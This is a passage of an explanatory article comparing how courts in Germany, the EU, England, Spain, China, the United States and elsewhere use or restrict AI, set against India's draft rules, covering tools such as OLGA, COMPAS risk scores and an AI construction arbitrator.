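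Stuttgart had more than 13,000 Dieselgate appeals pending in 2023. The law firms reused standard texts, and a single appeal could run to more than 180 pages. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes how OLGA extracts facts from the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply, then sorts the appeals into groups. These facts include the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. The judges chose the facts and defined the groups. They can see the passage each fact came from, and a judge resolves any contradictory answers OLGA finds.

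OLGA's work moved closer to the merits after June 2023, when Herrmann's court, the Federal Court of Justice, let buyers claim 5–15% of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. A buyer gets nothing if the benefit of driving the car and its remaining value together exceed the price. Suppose someone paid 30,000 euros, has had 16,000 euros' worth of driving and could still sell the car for 15,000. The total is 31,000 euros, so there is no loss left to compensate. OLGA can get the resale value from a commercial database, apply the judges' formula and put the figures into a standard decision that rejects the appeal without a hearing.

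A judge still has to approve that decision, but once the judges have agreed on the formula and the standard text, there is little to decide beyond whether the figures are right. OLGA therefore comes closer to determining outcomes than any tool in routine official use in India. The arrangement is defensible because judges settled the legal question first and the losing side can redo the arithmetic. The main danger is a misread mileage figure, which the judge can check against the file.

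Fewer than 5,000 of the more than 28,000 appeals filed in Stuttgart were left in autumn 2025. Spoenle gives OLGA much of the credit, but by then the Federal Court of Justice had also settled the main legal question and new claims were tapering off. The totals cannot show how many appeals the judges would have finished without the software.

### Frauke and the German red line

Frauke, a tool from the Frankfurt district court, is almost as famous as OLGA. IBM and the court built it in 2022 for passengers' claims against airlines. The judge was to decide who won, and Frauke would then suggest matching passages from earlier judgments. *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), a policy paper for the presidents of Germany's higher courts, says the project has ended and produced a demonstrator, though people often describe Frauke as if judges used it every day.

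Other German projects have gone further. Courts in Hildesheim and Osnabrück are testing MAKI, which summarises the parties' arguments in mass claims and sets them side by side. Hamburg is testing it too, and its higher regional court has proposed study visits with India, LiveLaw reported. Indian judges may therefore get to see it in use. The district court in Erding, near Munich airport, is piloting software that reads an airline claim and drafts a judgment.

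The Erding pilot is close to the "red line" in the court presidents' paper. The paper would allow AI to search, sort, translate and prepare, but not to weigh evidence, apply legal rules to the facts, exercise discretion or make predictions with direct legal consequences. It urges caution even with drafts that a judge reviews, because a draft may narrow or anchor the judge's thinking. It recommends less caution with fixed-rule systems, such as OLGA's damages formula, because anyone can retrace how they reached a result.

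The presidents would therefore probably reject the sentencing advice that India's draft could allow. They would also protect judges from pressure to use AI, including through performance reviews. Under India's draft, judges are free to ignore an AI tool, but their courts should justify refusing one.

Early in 2026 the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe, asked its members how their courts use AI. According to the German reply in the CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), the federal justice ministry and the main judges' association believe that fully automated decisions would violate the constitution, which entrusts judicial power to judges. Neither the Constitutional Court nor the Federal Court of Justice has ruled on judicial AI.

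### What does the EU regulate?

The European Union's AI Act regulates judicial AI rather like a risky product, which companies may sell if they meet safety requirements. A system counts as high-risk if it helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Its maker must manage the risks, test the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before using it, a court must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain a human activity.

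These duties do not apply to purely administrative systems. The Hungarian reply to the CCJE cites, as examples, systems that remove names from judgments or support communication between staff. OLGA would be harder to classify, because sorting appeals by engine type looks like preparation, but working out that a buyer has no damage left looks like applying the law to the facts.

Supreme Court Observer is broadly right that the EU regulates many judicial uses of AI while India would ban some of them, but the EU has bans too. Since February 2025, it has banned using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on a profile or personality traits. A score that also relies on verifiable facts about the person's criminal activity can be legal in the EU, but India's draft would ban both kinds of prediction. The EU is arguably stricter on legal research, because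 it classes a judge's AI research assistant as high-risk, whereas India lists research among the permitted uses.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, 24 days before the Chief Justice met Herrmann, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports the change, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. Many documents from before July, including the German court presidents' paper, give the old date.

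### What do judges' own rules say?

In England and Wales, judges work under guidance that their leadership last updated on 31 October 2025. According to the British reply to the CCJE, judges may find AI useful for summarising texts, writing presentations and administrative work, but the guidance warns them against using it for legal research or analysis. They must not enter confidential material into a public chatbot, and they are personally responsible for everything that appears in their name.

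This is almost the reverse of the Chief Justice's list, which begins with legal research. The English caution makes sense for public chatbots that invent cases, but less so for a tool that links every citation to the original judgment. The judiciary seems to recognise this, because it is piloting research tools. The guidance is less strict about summaries, despite the risk of omissions.

English judges also don't have to tell the parties that they have used AI, because they have never had to describe their preparatory work, whereas India's draft would require a declaration. In 2025 a tax judge, Christopher McNall, chose to disclose that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents in a case he decided on paper, and explained that he had checked the summaries. A court could copy this with little effort. The British reply also mentions isolated cases in which judges produced judgments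 with AI and faced disciplinary action.

In a binding instruction of 28 January 2026, Spain's judicial council ruled that AI may not make judicial decisions, evaluate facts or evidence, or interpret and apply the law on its own, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*. The words "on its own" leave the same gap as "alone" in India's draft, though the instruction also requires real, conscious and effective human control.

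The same news report describes a Spanish judge who used ChatGPT to draft a judgment and forgot to delete his questions. An investigator proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine of 501 euros, but the prosecutor's office saw no offence and wanted the case dropped. Even when there is a rule, officials can disagree about whether a judge who asked AI to write a judgment has broken it. Judges could face similar uncertainty under India's draft.

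UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. Their 15 principles keep decisions with human judges. Under the guidelines, a court should also show that a tool is necessary and proportionate before adopting it, whereas the Indian draft has a presumption in favour of adoption. An earlier UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and lawyers in 96 countries helps to explain why the agency wrote the guidelines. In that survey, 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had given them guidelines or training.

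The Philippine Supreme Court has adopted language very close to the Chief Justice's. Its 18 February 2026 framework for "human-centered augmented intelligence" does not allow AI to replace judicial decision-making, according to the Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026).

### China

On paper, China's position is also close to the Chief Justice's. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, said in an opinion that AI must never decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Under the opinion, judges may use AI's results only for reference, remain responsible for the judgment, and may stop using the tools at any time.

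The same opinion encourages uses that India's draft would forbid or allow only with special approval. Chinese courts use AI to find similar cases, suggest sentences and draft documents. Shanghai's system for criminal cases, known as 206, checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent. It can also assess how dangerous a suspect is when officials decide whether to make an arrest. In 2024, a court in Shenzhen began using a language model that helps judges with cases from filing to the draft judgment.

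Some Chinese courts also use software that warns when a proposed judgment differs from judgments in similar cases, and the warning may go to the judge's superiors. The judge can still reject the warning, but has a personal reason to follow it. In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), the legal scholars Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues describe Chinese courts as world leaders in using such analysis to monitor judges and standardise decisions. They also found that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested, and warned that judges could lose authority.

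Warnings could help in a country where sentences vary widely without reason. But if judges' employers see the warnings, a rule that gives judges the final decision no longer protects their independence very well. India's draft permits performance assessments, which could create the same pressure if they affected judges' careers.

### Risk scores in the United States

COMPAS is the best-known example of the kind of tool India's ban on risk scoring would exclude. Developed by a private company now called Equivant, it combines a person's criminal record with answers to a questionnaire about matters such as work, friends and family, and produces scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, although the company kept its formula secret. The court barred judges from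 letting the score determine the sentence and required that it come with written warnings about its limits.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of those rated high-risk reoffend and 10% of those rated low-risk do.

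| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk | 80 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk but do not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 64% (32 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |

The rating means the same in both groups, yet a person in group A who would never reoffend is six times as likely to get the bad rating as such a person in the other group. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment can make the scores fair in both senses unless the predictions are perfect. Biased arrest records make this worse. A court has to choose which kind of fairness it wants, but in the United States the company that designs the score has often made that choice.

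India's complete ban goes further than the rules in most other legal systems. American courts still use risk scores. In mid-2026 Supreme Court Observer described COMPAS as still in use in parts of the country, and New Jersey has used a simpler score, with a published formula, in decisions on release before trial since 2017. California's voters, however, rejected a law in 2020 that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. In England, probation officers use scores in the reports they write for judges before sentencing.

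### Does any country have a robot judge?

Estonia does not have a robot judge, although it is often cited as an example. In 2019 Wired reported that the country was designing one for claims below 7,000 euros, which Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022. Estonia's 2026 reply to the CCJE describes only trial use of AI by selected judges. AI might one day decide standard procedural points alone, such as court fees and some deadlines. Estonia also hopes that AI can predict the outcome for people before they sue. India's draft bans courts from using AI for this kind of prediction.

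China's "virtual judges" have caused similar confusion. The Beijing Internet Court introduced one in 2019, an animated woman who answers litigants' questions about procedure, much as an Indian court's chatbot does. Albania has an AI "virtual minister" called Diella, but its courts do not use AI.

Ukraine may come closest. The CCJE compilation describes a planned pilot in which AI would draft decisions in minor cases such as traffic and parking violations. The person concerned must agree, and a judge must sign or reject the draft within 14 days. The judge's review would be a weaker safeguard if each judge received many drafts, since a judge with 500 parking cases would probably sign them in batches. Ukraine's Supreme Court bans the automatic drafting of court decisions, so the government would have to reconcile the pilot with the courts' own rules.

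Germany has gone further with much older technology. For decades its courts have let computers process payment orders, which a creditor can request without proving the debt. The creditor can have the order enforced unless the debtor objects, in which case the dispute can go to a judge. The software follows fixed rules, so it is not AI under the EU's definition. The procedure treats silence as acceptance of the claim, which is risky because some people never open the letter.

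### Arbitration by consent

The best counterexample to the Chief Justice's position comes from arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let a private person, rather than a court, decide it. Courts normally enforce the decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The AAA had trained it on more than 1,500 past construction cases and refined it with human arbitrators' help.

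Both sides must agree to use the service. The AI first summarises their claims and evidence, and the parties can correct any mistakes in the summary. It then analyses the documents, proposes who should win and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, signs it and is responsible for the award. The AI does nearly all the work before that review, including the legal reasoning that Germany's court presidents would reserve for humans.

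Letting the parties correct the summary is the best feature, and courts could borrow it. The contractor knows that a photograph proves the wall was crooked and will notice if the summary omits it. Correcting the summary also gives the parties a kind of hearing, which should make the process seem fairer, as in the American experiments on robot judges.

Consent matters because an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement. Two companies could settle their dispute by tossing a coin, so they can surely choose carefully designed software. A person accused of a crime has made no such agreement, and the state cannot treat the case as a private bargain. Consent is weaker, though, when a small plumbing firm has to accept the AI service in a large contractor's standard contract to get the job. A provider could reduce this problem by asking both sides to consent again after the dispute has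 begun.

The modest stakes matter too. The dispute is only about money, and the arbitrator does not have to judge a witness's credibility in person. But mistakes are harder to correct than in court. American judges can set aside an award for fraud or bias, but generally not because the arbitrator misread the contract. A small firm that loses 80,000 dollars through such a mistake may not survive, so human review of the draft is more important than the modest stakes suggest.

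The start-up behind Arbitrus, another American service, has promoted arbitration in which software makes the award with no human arbitrator. Whether courts would enforce such awards seems largely untested. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a human being. The EU's high-risk class also covers AI that does similar work in arbitration, as the Finnish reply to the CCJE notes, so a European version of the AAA's service would probably have to meet the duties that start in December 2027.

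Justice Bagchi's proposed AI courts for divorce by mutual consent would also rely on the parties' agreement, but the spouses would have agreed on the result rather than on the decision-maker. An Indian court must also make sure that neither spouse agreed under pressure. The builders' documents may contain everything an arbitrator needs, but a wife's signature doesn't show whether she signed out of fear.
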